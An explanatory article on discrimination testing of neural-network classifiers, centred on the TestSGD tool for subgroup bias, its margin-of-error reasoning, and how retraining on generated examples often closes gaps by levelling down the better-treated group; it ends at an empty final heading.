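# Retraining neural networks on the results of discrimination tests

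## What is subtle bias, and what does a discrimination test measure?

A discrimination test checks whether a machine-learning model treats people differently because of traits such as race, sex or age. The tester runs the model on many inputs and looks for differences in the outputs that correspond to the trait. If the model is a neural network, engineers can also turn the results into new training examples and retrain the network, hoping to reduce the difference. The practice is recent and comes from software engineering, where researchers treat unfair behaviour as a kind of bug. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers on such tests and found that 89% of the work had appeared since 2019.

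Most of the models in this research are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse the loan". The description is a row of features such as income, savings, age and the amount requested. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, and the last layer produces a score. In the two-label case described in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a score of zero or more gives the positive label and a lower score gives the negative one. The connections between units have strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's labels match those in a file of past cases as closely as possible. Retraining means doing this again, from scratch or from the current weights, on the original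 file plus new examples.

Race can affect such a system's decisions even if nobody writes a rule about race into it. If the past cases contain a pattern that disadvantages some group, training tends to reproduce it. A protected attribute is a trait that should not affect the decision, usually race, sex or age. The favourable label is the outcome the person would want, such as getting the loan. Deleting the protected attributes from the data is not enough to remove the bias, because other features can carry the same information. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) mentions the American zip code, which can stand in for race.

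### Discrimination against individuals and against groups

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) explains the two main kinds of discrimination with an imaginary bank whose software decides on loans. Each applicant's race is either green or purple.

Individual discrimination concerns a single application. Suppose the software refuses a green applicant. The tester copies the application, changes "green" to "purple", leaves the name, income, savings, employment and requested amount as they were, and runs the software again. If it now grants the loan, the original application is a discriminatory instance, and the two applications together form a discriminatory pair. In symbols, with M for the model, an input x is a discriminatory instance if some input x′ exists such that

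x′ equals x in every unprotected feature, x′ differs from x in at least one protected attribute, and M(x′) ≠ M(x).

A tiny change in a neural network's score can be enough to change its decision, as when the purple version scores 0.1 and the green one scores −0.1, on opposite sides of zero. Ma and colleagues also describe a looser definition that lets the unprotected features differ slightly, reasoning that two nearly identical applicants deserve the same answer too.

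This kind of test is practical because the tester only compares two outputs of the same model and doesn't need to know which applicants deserved a loan. The applicants don't have to be real either. A computer can generate thousands of applications and measure the fraction whose label changes when the protected attributes change. Galhotra and colleagues call this fraction the causal discrimination score.

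Group discrimination concerns rates. Take a group G, which some condition on the protected attributes defines, and a label l. The group fairness score, in the form that Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, use to search for hidden groups, is

score(G, l) = | P(M(x) = l, given x inside G) − P(M(x) = l, given x outside G) |.

The score is the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities of getting the label. It ranges from 0, when the rates are equal, to 1, when everyone in one group gets the label and no one in the other does. If the imaginary bank lends to 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones, the score is 0.65 − 0.23 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points. Galhotra and colleagues define their group score slightly differently, as the highest rate among all the groups minus the lowest, but with two groups the formulas give the same result.

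Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a group does better or worse than everybody else. Zhang and Wang illustrate it with white men aged 40 to 59, in a model that predicts a high income for 28% of them and for 10% of everybody else. The score is 18 points, and in this case the men do better.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the software refuses one green applicant whom it would have approved as purple, and one purple applicant whom it would have approved as green. The approval rates balance and the group score is zero, although race decided both refusals. Galhotra and colleagues give another case, in which the bank lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the largest savings. The rates match, but the bank chooses borrowers differently in each group. If the software instead looks only at income and savings, changing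 the age on an application never changes the decision, so there are no discriminatory instances with respect to age. But approval rates will still differ by age if the bank's older customers are also richer. A network can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a network that engineers have retrained against one kind of discrimination needs a separate test for the other kind.

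### Bias against a combination of attributes

A test of group discrimination covers only the groups that someone thought to define. Testers usually compare groups on one attribute at a time, such as women with men, then one ethnic group with another. The following table uses invented numbers to show how a lender's model can pass both checks.

| Loans approved | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both groups |
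| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 360 of 800 (45%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |
| Women | 240 of 400 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 850 of 1,700 (50%) |

The model approves half of the men and half of the women, and half of group A and half of group B, so the group fairness scores for sex and ethnicity are both zero. But it approves only 10% of the women in group B. It approves 840 of the other 1,600 applicants, or 52.5%, so the score for women in group B is 42.5 points.

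At the general rate of 50%, the 100 women in group B would have received 50 loans, but they received 10. Forty extra approvals for women in group A bring the approval rate for all women back to 50%, and forty extra approvals for men in group B do the same for group B. Because there are few women in group B, a modest surplus elsewhere is enough to offset a drastic gap in their approval rate.

Zhang and Wang use the phrase "subtle group discrimination" for discrimination involving groups defined by a combination of protected attributes. "Subtle" means that a test can easily miss the gap between groups, even though the gap may be very large.

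Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) described the problem earlier in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The term "fairness gerrymandering" compares it to drawing electoral districts so that an unfair result looks fair. In their extreme example, the population is split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier gives the positive label only to black men and white women. The positive rate is then 50% for each race and each sex, but either 0% or 100% for each combination. They also found similar, less extreme violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, reports experiments in which common fairness methods often equalised the rates for each attribute but left substantial gaps for combinations.

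*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) cites a legal example of this pattern, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, an American employment case in which the plaintiffs alleged discrimination based on race and sex combined.

Checking every combination of protected attributes is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, so ten attributes already give 1,024. A tester also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Pointing this out would only restate that the classifier makes mistakes. A workable test needs groups that a person can describe and that are large enough to matter. Zhang and Wang describe theirs with rule sets, which are short lists of conditions such as "male, white, aged 40 to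 59".

### Four datasets that recur

Experiments on retraining use a small stock of public datasets. The particulars below follow Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | Origin | What the model predicts | Usual protected attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Income, also called Adult | 48,842 | United States, 1994 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | Sex, race, age |
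| German Credit | 1,000 | Germany, 1973–1975 | Whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Portugal, 2008–2013 | Whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit | Age, sometimes marital status |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years | Race, sex, sometimes age |

The COMPAS dataset is named after a risk-assessment tool for criminal defendants. Experiments do not always use the datasets in the same way. For example, Zhang and Wang train their network to predict whether the tool's risk score is high, so in effect it learns to imitate the tool. They also list 600 records for German Credit, although the full dataset has 1,000.

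"Favourable" is also a loose word for some of these labels. An applicant wants a good credit rating, but a client gains nothing from a prediction that they will open a term deposit, and a defendant would want to avoid a prediction of high recidivism risk. The group fairness score can be computed for any label, so a reader has to check which label an experiment counted before deciding who was better off.

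All four datasets remain in use. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) tests a new method on them and one other. Researchers use them more out of habit than for their quality. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit in fairness research between 2014 and mid-2021, and documents serious defects in each. The $50,000 threshold in Adult is arbitrary, and measured fairness depends heavily on it. The COMPAS labels record arrests, which depend on which places and people the police watch as well as on who commits crimes. In German Credit, one code covers both men who are single and women who are married, separated or divorced, so researchers cannot recover the applicants' sex, although many studies have used it as a protected attribute. Results for sex on that dataset deserve very little weight. The other results can be used to compare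 methods, but they are weak evidence of what a method would do at a bank or in a court today.

### From a test result to a retrained network

The cycle that connects testing to repair has four steps. First, the tester runs the network on real records and slightly altered copies to get either a list of discriminatory instances or a list of groups with their scores. Second, an engineer uses these results to generate new examples, typically by making small changes to a real record, known as a seed, and gives them labels that counteract the measured difference. Third, the engineer adds the examples to the original data and retrains the network. Fourth, the tester repeats the test on the retrained network and checks that it still classifies ordinary cases accurately. If the remaining gap is too large, they can repeat the cycle. Ma and colleagues regard this retraining as the typical repair and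 as easy to deploy, but note that it takes substantial resources and requires the original training data, which an organisation may lack if it got its model from someone else.

Someone first has to decide whether the measured difference is a wrong that needs repair. Galhotra and colleagues stress that discrimination in their sense "is not necessarily bad", since software that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs should discriminate between them. Cases about people are harder. In German Credit, 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under are labeled "bad risk", against 27.2% of older borrowers. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would have a group fairness score of 14.9 points for age. A lender cannot tell from this score how much of the gap comes from missed payments and how much from the way the bank chose its borrowers, or whether age is a legitimate ground for refusing credit.

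These are questions for people who know the field and the law. D'Aloisio and Moussa leave it to decision-makers and domain experts to choose which groups to compare, which outcome counts as positive and how to measure bias. Someone must also decide how large a gap to tolerate. Chen and colleagues consider a required score of exactly zero too strict in practice, but find no easy way to set a better threshold. Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Zhang and Wang therefore treat retraining as an optional last stage, for differences that people have judged harmful.

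## How does a test find a hidden subgroup and turn it into retraining data?

Zhang and Wang built the program TestSGD with Jun Sun and Bing Sun. It searches for combinations of protected attributes that go with a difference in the network's labels, measures each difference, and generates training examples to counteract the largest. It needs the network, the training records and a list of the protected attributes. Because it only runs the network on inputs and records the labels, it also works when the tester cannot inspect the network's weights.

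The preprint appeared in August 2022 and the journal version in September 2023. In the journal version, Zhang and Wang renamed the group fairness score the "group discrimination score", a better name because a high value is bad. The journal abstract otherwise describes the same sequence of a rule set, a sampled score with an error bound, and retraining. The algorithms and figures below come from the preprint.

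### Building the groups

TestSGD begins with rules, each of which is a condition on one protected attribute. For an attribute with a fixed list of values, a rule selects at least one value but not all of them. Race in Census Income has five values, which gives 2^5 − 2 = 30 rules, such as "white" and "anything but white". For a continuous attribute such as age, TestSGD divides the range into ten intervals of equal width (binning), and a rule covers one or more neighbouring intervals, but not all ten. This gives 54 rules. If ages run from 0 to 100, "40 to 59" and "30 or over" are both rules, but "35 to 44" is not, because it starts and ends partway through an interval.

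A rule set takes at most one rule from each attribute and joins them with "and". With two rules for sex, 30 for race and 54 for age, and the option of leaving out any attribute but not all three, there are 3 × 31 × 55 − 1 = 5,114 possible rule sets. Many of them describe very few people, so TestSGD drops any rule set whose support, the share of training records that satisfy all its rules, is below 5%. This left 880 rule sets on Census Income and 13,282 on the Crime dataset, which describes almost 2,000 American communities and has ten protected attributes, all of them percentages.

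*Fairpriori* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares TestSGD with its own tool and describes TestSGD's search as relying on Apriori, a standard algorithm that avoids listing every combination of conditions. Adding a condition can only shrink a group, so if "male and over 90" falls below the threshold, the search doesn't need to try it with each race. The pseudocode in the TestSGD preprint lists all the combinations first and filters them afterwards, which produces the same rule sets more slowly.

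Some minimum subgroup size is unavoidable, because many combinations contain very few records, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) also leaves out very small subgroups, because equal treatment of their few records in a dataset does not guarantee equal treatment in the population.

But the preprint is inconsistent about the 5% threshold. The formal definition and the algorithm apply it to the whole rule set. According to a later remark, it applies to each single rule, and the combination may cover fewer people. In that case, some of the reported groups could be much smaller than 5%.

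The threshold also applies to only one side of the comparison. On Bank Marketing, the top-ranked rule set is "aged 10 to 89", which must include nearly every client. The network predicts that 3.3% of them will open a term deposit, against 41.5% of the clients outside the rule set, whom Zhang and Wang describe as older than 90. The 38.2-point score therefore depends on a group that is probably tiny. Zhang and Wang give men aged 100 or over as an example of a group the threshold should exclude, since any gap there would probably reflect a shortage of data. But the threshold does not exclude very old clients when they are the people outside the rule set.

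### Sampling and scoring

For each remaining rule set, TestSGD estimates how often the network gives a label inside the group and how often it does so outside. The training file may contain too few members of a group to estimate these rates well, so TestSGD generates more. It picks a seed record that satisfies the rule set, picks one unprotected feature at random, and moves it up or down by 1 if it is a whole number or by 0.01 if it is a decimal. A white man of 45 who works 40 hours a week might become an otherwise identical man who works 41. The protected attributes don't change, so the new record still belongs to the group. TestSGD does the same with seeds from outside the group.

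The small steps are meant to keep the new inputs close to the network's training data, but a small change in a number can be a large change in meaning. If a file stores occupations as code numbers, a step of 1 replaces an occupation with the next one in the list, which may be unrelated.

The network then labels at least 1,000 inputs from each side, and the score is the difference between the two sides' rates. TestSGD repeats this for every rule set, ranks the scores and reports those above the level the user will tolerate.

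The user still has to look at the two rates to see which group does better. Zhou and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, where TestSGD returned a score of 0.33, with a margin of 0.04, for African American men and the label "low risk". Their own tool, which counts labels directly on the real records, found that the network rated 36.4% of African American men as low risk, against 55.8% of all defendants. Since these men make up 42.5% of the records, the rate for everybody else must be about 70%, a gap of about 34 points to the men's disadvantage. If both figures come from the same network, as they seem to, sampling and direct counting give similar results.

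Text needs a different procedure because comments have no column for sex or race. Zhang and Wang use a list of 48 identity terms in four categories: gender, race, religion and age. The gender category has 14 terms, including "female", "gay" and "lesbian". Each rule requires one term to be present, and a rule set can combine terms from different categories, such as "gay" and "taoist". To get more comments containing "gay", TestSGD takes comments that contain another gender term and swaps it, so that "I am a lesbian" becomes "I am a gay". Replacing other words with synonyms, the closest equivalent to small numerical steps, would not produce comments about the desired group. Swapping also helps correct for imbalance in a dataset where some terms appear mostly in hostile comments.

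The support threshold is much weaker for text because it counts texts that contain any term from the category, so "taoist" can pass even if almost no texts in the file contain the word. The score also means something different. With loan applicants, TestSGD leaves the protected attribute alone and varies something else, but with text it changes the identity term itself, much as a test for individual discrimination does. A high score therefore shows that the word affects the network's label, but not necessarily that the network mistreats the comments in which people use it.

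### The margin of error

Suppose the network gives a label to a share φ of all the inputs that the sampling procedure could produce, and the tester estimates φ from n independent draws. The estimate has a standard deviation of √(φ(1 − φ)/n), and in about 95% of cases it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. The margin of error for one rate is therefore

ε = 1.96 × √(φ(1 − φ)/n).

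The score is the absolute difference between two estimated rates. If each estimate is within its own margin, the score is wrong by at most the sum of the two margins. The error in the difference is largest when one rate is too high and the other too low, and taking the absolute value cannot increase it. The two samples are independent, so the probability that both estimates are within their margins is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. TestSGD keeps drawing inputs until the sum of the margins is at most 0.05.

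Zhang and Wang work through the rule set "male, white, aged 40 to 59" on Census Income. The network predicts a high income for 283 of 1,000 inputs inside the group and 91 of 1,000 outside it. The margins are

inside: 1.96 × √(0.283 × 0.717 / 1,000) = 0.028

outside: 1.96 × √(0.091 × 0.909 / 1,000) = 0.018

The two margins of error add up to 0.046, so the sampling stops. The score is 28.3% − 9.1% = 19.2%, and with 90.25% confidence the true score lies between 14.6% and 23.8%. TestSGD needs the most inputs, a little over 1,500 from each group, when the rates are near 50%, because the margins are widest there.

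For a single rule set, the bound is more cautious than it needs to be, because the two errors often partly cancel. The usual formula for a difference combines the margins as √(0.028² + 0.018²) = 0.033 at 95% confidence. A margin of 0.046 corresponds to about 99% confidence.

### How far the guarantee reaches

That calculation applies to a rule set chosen before anyone has seen the scores. TestSGD instead reports the highest of hundreds or thousands of scores, each with its own chance of error. At 90.25% confidence, as many as 86 of the 880 scores on Census Income, and 1,295 of the 13,282 on Crime, could on average lie outside their margins. Even at 99%, about 130 of the Crime scores could. Scores that sampling noise has pushed up are also more likely to rank at the top. Kearns and colleagues warn that auditing all possible subgroups creates "a severe multiple-hypothesis testing problem".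 They restrict the kinds of group that an audit may consider, and prove error bounds that hold for all of these groups at once.

This matters less when the gap is large. The top score on Crime is 60.7 points, which sampling noise of a few points can't explain. The results for IMDB, a set of film reviews that a network sorts into positive and negative, are much less certain. TestSGD tested 876 rule sets there, and for the highest-scoring one both rates are near 50%. If the network treated all the groups alike and the rates were always near 50%, chance alone would usually produce a top score of about 6 points in a single run. Zhang and Wang report a top score of 6.6 points, for reviews containing "european" and "young". They average their results over three runs, which reduces the noise if they averaged scores for the same rule set, but I would not put much weight on a gap this small.

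 A tester can remove this bias cheaply by drawing fresh samples for the winning rule set and reporting the new score.

The margin also applies to the inputs that TestSGD generates, which are not a random sample of the public. In Zhang and Wang's 600-record version of German Credit, a group at the 5% threshold has 30 real members, and 1,000 generated inputs contain about 33 near-copies of each. The network will usually give all the copies of one person the same label, so the sample holds little more information than 30 people would. The margin for a rate of 28.3% is therefore about 16 points, rather than the 2.8 points that the formula gives for 1,000 independent draws, and generating more copies doesn't narrow it.

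If the records come from one bank or one decade, the score applies only to that bank or decade. Themis, the tool built by Galhotra and colleagues, can measure discrimination on a population profile that the user supplies, but it then gives no confidence level, because the result depends on how accurate the profile is. Zhou and colleagues count records directly instead of sampling, and present the absence of a margin of error as an advantage of their tool. The count is exact for the records in the file, but the uncertainty about people outside the file remains.

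### Two other ways to search

Zhang and Wang compare TestSGD with two earlier methods on the same networks. One of them, Themis, takes each combination of attribute values, fills in the other features at random from a description of valid inputs, and returns the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. It applies the same margin formula to each group's rate separately, not to the difference. It also saves time by skipping some combinations of attributes. If the gap for race already exceeds the user's threshold, the gap for race and age together must too, so Themis doesn't measure the combined gap.

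Kearns and colleagues search for subgroups during training. One algorithm repeatedly looks for the group that the current classifier treats most unfairly, and another adjusts the classifier. In the version that Zhang and Wang ran, a person belongs to a group if a weighted sum of their protected attributes exceeds some value. Such sums can define groups that no short list of conditions can, but they are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that the program returns a column of ones and zeros showing who belongs to the group, but doesn't describe the group.

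The table gives the highest scores that Zhang and Wang report, in percentage points. Law School is a dataset of more than 20,000 records for predicting who passes the bar exam.

| Dataset | TestSGD | Themis | Subgroup search during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Income | 20.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Bank Marketing | 38.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| COMPAS | 62.4 | 67.3 | 22.4 |
| Law School | 15.0 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
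| Crime | 60.7 | No result in 24 hours | 38.8 |

On Bank Marketing, Themis's score is 30 points lower than TestSGD's, probably because the two tools generate different inputs. If they used the same inputs and the same age bands, Themis could never have the lower score, because the rate for a large group is an average of the rates for its parts, and two such averages can't be further apart than the highest and lowest parts. Themis fills in features at random, so a 20-year-old is as likely as a 70-year-old to have large savings, and its score reflects how the network uses age itself. TestSGD uses near-copies of real clients, so its score also captures differences that arise because older clients have different finances. TestSGD's score on this dataset also depends on the very small group of the oldest clients.

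Zhang and Wang count TestSGD's larger gaps as an advantage over the search during training. But Kearns and colleagues' search multiplies each group's distance from the general rate by the group's share of the population, so small groups score low even when their gaps are large. In the invented lender's table above, women in group B are 40 points below the general approval rate but make up only one applicant in 17, so their weighted gap is 2.4 points. This weighted measure can never exceed 25 points. The 38.8 in the table must therefore be an unweighted gap, which the search is not designed to maximise. TestSGD's clearer advantage is that a person can read its rule sets and decide whether the difference is unfair.

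### Making the retraining data

If people judge the difference harmful, TestSGD uses the rule set to generate new examples. Zhang and Wang do this only for the top-ranked rule set of each network. TestSGD makes small changes to seeds, as before, to generate more members of the group, then runs the original network on them. It keeps only those with what Zhang and Wang call the "opposite label" and adds them to the training data with that label.

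TestSGD keeps generated members of the group who receive the "opposite" label, which has to mean the label that the group receives less often than other people do. On COMPAS, the network predicts a high risk score for 20.7% of men aged 40 or over who are Hispanic or of "other" race, and for 83.1% of everybody else. TestSGD keeps the generated men whom the network rates as high risk. That is also the less common label within the group, but choosing the less common label wouldn't work on Census Income, where the network predicts a high income for 29.9% of the top-ranked group and 9.7% of everybody else. High earners are the minority in that group, and adding more of them would widen the gap. The group's rate of high-income predictions fell after retraining, which is consistent with this reading of "opposite".

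Adding such examples changes the proportion of labels the network must fit. In an invented file of 7,000 defendants, 70 of the 350 members of a group, or 20%, have the label "high risk". Adding 50 high-risk examples to the group raises the share to 120 of 400, or 30%. Adding 700, which is 10% of the file, raises it to 770 of 1,050, or 73%. Everyone else's records stay the same. Because the protected attributes are among the network's inputs, training can fit the new proportion by raising the whole group's risk scores, so that members who were just below the threshold are now classified as high risk. A modest addition to the file can therefore have a large effect on a small group. On COMPAS, the score fell from 62.4 to 4.2 points.

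The new labels come from the network that failed the test, and nobody checks them against outcomes or with an expert. If the network wrongly rates a man as high risk, TestSGD may add many slightly altered copies of him with the same wrong label. The examples also don't correct any individual decision, because the original network already gives each one the label it carries. Retraining can close the gap between the groups without giving the network new information about which members of the group are actually risky.

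The choice of examples also affects who can benefit. Suppose a lender's network approves too few members of some group. TestSGD would add members whom the network already approves, who will tend to have high incomes or large savings. Retraining helps refused members only if the network links the added approvals to group membership. If it links them to income, which already explained those approvals, the poorer applicants may gain nothing. The engineer cannot tell in advance which will happen, and so has to test the network again after retraining.

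Zhang and Wang start with 50 new examples and gradually increase the number to 10% of the original dataset, looking for the lowest score they can reach without reducing accuracy. They measure the score on the same rule set each time. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes the repair look slightly better than it is, just as picking the highest score in the search makes the original problem look slightly worse than it is. Both errors exaggerate the improvement. For COMPAS, where the score fell by 58 points, the exaggeration is negligible, but for the text networks, whose highest scores before retraining were only 6.5 and 6.6 points, it could account for a substantial part of the change.

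## Who gains when retraining closes the gap between groups?

Zhang and Wang retrained eight networks on examples that TestSGD generated, and the group fairness score fell for all of them. A score can fall because outcomes improve for the worse-treated group or because they worsen for the better-treated group. The preprint gives the rates behind each score, so readers can tell which happened. All figures in the table are percentages, before and after retraining.

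| Dataset | Group inside the rule set | Label counted | Accuracy | Score | Rate inside | Rate outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Income | Men aged 40–79, white or Asian-Pacific Islander | High income | 86.1 → 86.2 | 20.2 → 10.1 | 29.9 → 18.9 | 9.7 → 8.8 |
| Bank Marketing | Clients aged 10–89 | Will open a deposit | 91.6 → 90.6 | 38.2 → 5.4 | 3.3 → 6.9 | 41.5 → 12.3 |
| German Credit | Women aged 60–69 | Good credit | 100 → 100 | 21.9 → 7.3 | 72.3 → 45.9 | 50.6 → 53.2 |
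| COMPAS | Men aged 40 or over, Hispanic or other race | High risk | 79.0 → 78.5 | 62.4 → 4.2 | 20.7 → 80.9 | 83.1 → 85.1 |
| Law School | Black men | Will pass the bar exam | 95.2 → 95.1 | 15.0 → 7.5 | 84.5 → 92.3 | 99.5 → 99.8 |
| Crime | Places where at least 40% of women are divorced and at most 80% of residents are white | High violent crime | 93.9 → 98.1 | 60.7 → 51.4 | 83.8 → 90.6 | 23.2 → 39.2 |
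| Wikipedia comments | Comments containing "gay" and "taoist" | Toxic | 93.9 → 95.5 | 6.5 → 0.4 | 13.0 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 8.0 |
| IMDB reviews | Reviews containing "european" and "young" | Positive | 86.7 → about 84 | 6.6 → 3.3 | 56.0 → 43.7 | 49.4 → 40.4 |

The preprint has some small inconsistencies. Its text gives the first COMPAS score as 57.7%, but the two rates differ by 62.4 points, so the table is probably right. The Law School group is labeled "Asian or Black" men in the search results and Black men in the retraining results, although the rates are identical. Zhang and Wang still describe the loss of accuracy as negligible in the abstract of the journal version.

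### Reading the rates

COMPAS has the largest improvement on paper. But the gap closed because the rate of high-risk labels for the older Hispanic and other-race men rose by 60 points, almost to the level of everybody else's. The men lost their low-risk ratings, and no other defendants gained from it. (The starting rate of 83.1% for everybody else is itself strange. The network that Zhou and colleagues tested on the same dataset rated 55.8% of all defendants as low risk, so the two teams probably prepared the data differently.)

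Three other networks show the same pattern. On Census Income, high-income predictions fell by 11 points for the better-treated men and by about 1 point for everybody else. On IMDB, positive predictions fell by 12.3 points inside the group and by 9 outside it, so the gap narrowed by only 3.3 points. On Crime, predictions of high violent crime became more common everywhere, but rose more in the communities that had been better off, and most of the gap remained. Zhang and Wang attribute this weak result to the dataset's many continuous protected attributes and more than 100 features, and expect a repair to need much more added data.

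So on half of the networks neither group did better, if a high-income prediction counts as favourable and a high-crime prediction as unfavourable. Some of the smaller changes, such as the 2-point rise for other defendants on COMPAS, are within sampling error, but they are not gains.

On three networks, one group gained and the other lost. On Bank Marketing, the rate for clients under 90 rose by 3.6 points and the rate for the oldest clients fell by 29.2, so nearly nine-tenths of the change came from the fall. On German Credit, women in their sixties began 21.9 points ahead of other borrowers and finished 7.3 points behind. The gap shrank by two-thirds, but its size alone hides the reversal. On the Wikipedia network, comments containing "gay" and "taoist" benefited, while the network flagged an additional 15 of every 1,000 other comments as toxic.

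Law School is the only dataset on which the rates for both groups improved. The share of the worse-treated men predicted to pass the bar rose from 84.5% to 92.3%, while the share for everybody else stayed above 99%.

These differences largely depend on whether the rule set describes the better-treated or the worse-treated group. TestSGD adds examples only to the group the rule set describes, so the new examples are favourable if that group is worse off and unfavourable if it is better off. The described group was treated better on Census Income, German Credit, COMPAS and IMDB, and its outcomes worsened on all four. It was treated worse on the other four datasets, and its outcomes improved on all but Crime.

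An engineer could instead have added low-risk examples to COMPAS for everybody else. This would have taken far more data, because the older men probably make up only 5% to 10% of the records. They dropped out of the results when Zhang and Wang raised the minimum group size from 5% to 10%.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off without helping the other group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why fairness methods tend towards it. Equal treatment, in the sense of a zero score, only requires the two groups' rates to match, at any level from 0% to 100%, and engineers usually choose the level that keeps accuracy highest. Changing the label of a case the classifier is unsure about reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to equalise the rates is to change uncertain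 cases in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Raising the worse-treated group all the way to the other group's rate would mean overriding confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loss to the better-treated group that does not itself help the other group. Most of the change on Bank Marketing also fits this definition, because taking favourable predictions away from the oldest clients did not give any to younger ones.

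For tabular data, the effect usually seems milder than it was on COMPAS. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight repair methods on 32 tasks with one protected attribute each, from datasets including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the share of favourable predictions fell significantly for the privileged group in 52.0% and rose significantly for the unprivileged group in 64.1%. It fell for the unprivileged group in only 3.1%. Reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others, had typical results. On average it lowered the privileged group's rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the unprivileged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off and contrast it with earlier studies of images and text, in which repairs made things worse for everybody.

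TestSGD did worse than this on three of its six tabular networks. A likely reason is that the eight methods start with a named disadvantaged group, whereas TestSGD starts with whichever group has the largest gap.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. Chen and colleagues took the best of the eight methods and applied it only to the unprivileged group. That group kept its gains and the privileged group lost nothing. Compared with applying the method to everyone, overall accuracy was about the same and the share of favourable predictions was only about one point higher. Much of the privileged group's loss was therefore unnecessary, which supports Mittelstadt and colleagues' criticism.

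Other repairs can make everyone worse off. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines a method that gives each group its own decision threshold so that error rates match. Those rates must be achievable for every group, so the group for which the model works worst sets the limit, and the method tends to lower performance for the others to that level. An audit can then show a real improvement in fairness even though performance has dropped in every group.

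The problem has also appeared outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusted its delivery of advertisements to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the intended imbalance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities, an outcome the settlement's targets did not rule out. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest a simple safeguard. If the platform must show such advertisements as many times as it would have without the fairness rule, at least one group has to benefit.

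### Is it ever justified?

The philosophical case for levelling down begins with the idea that inequality is bad in itself. For a strict egalitarian, who holds that only equality matters, the retrained COMPAS network is an improvement because it treats the two groups almost alike. The levelling-down objection is that a change cannot make things better if it is better for nobody. In one version, a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard, and someone who cared only about equality would have to prefer that all three drown.

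Few egalitarians hold that view. Most are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare. They can accept that levelling down achieves something but still think the loss of welfare outweighs it. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off and do not care about the size of the gap in itself. They would see no gain in the COMPAS result, because the worse-treated defendants did not benefit.

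The disagreement therefore has little practical effect unless the loss brings some benefit. It can when a resource is limited. A lender with a fixed sum to lend cannot approve more women without approving fewer men, and a college may be unable to fund every sports team as well as its most favoured men's teams. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage, to press for extending the right to everyone. Neither reason applies to COMPAS. Giving one man a low-risk rating does not stop anyone else from getting one, and it is hard to see his age and ethnicity as an entrenched privilege.

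Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court allowed the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a case about spousal benefits, the Court reasoned that a government can cure unequal treatment either by withdrawing a benefit from the favoured group or by extending it to the other group. The closest parallel to the COMPAS result comes from Britain, where the House of Lords ruled in 2004 against a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial but did not apply to British citizens. The government responded with powers that applied to citizens too.

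Mittelstadt and colleagues find that American law is relatively tolerant of levelling down because it focuses on equal treatment. European Union law gives more weight to whether people's position improves, so it is harder to satisfy by levelling down. They also point out that claimants rarely ask for levelling down. For example, people who sue over exclusion from a pension scheme want to join it, and they gain nothing if the employer abolishes it.

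As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set rate of favourable predictions or of correctly identified cases. Lowering the best-treated group's rate does not help meet this requirement. On the Adult dataset, they raised the rate of high-income predictions for women to match the rate for men and left the men's predictions unchanged. This reduced accuracy more than the standard method did, and they demonstrated it only on the training data. Someone also has to choose the minimum, which they consider an advantage because it forces a discussion about how much harm is acceptable.

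### Was the favourable prediction correct?

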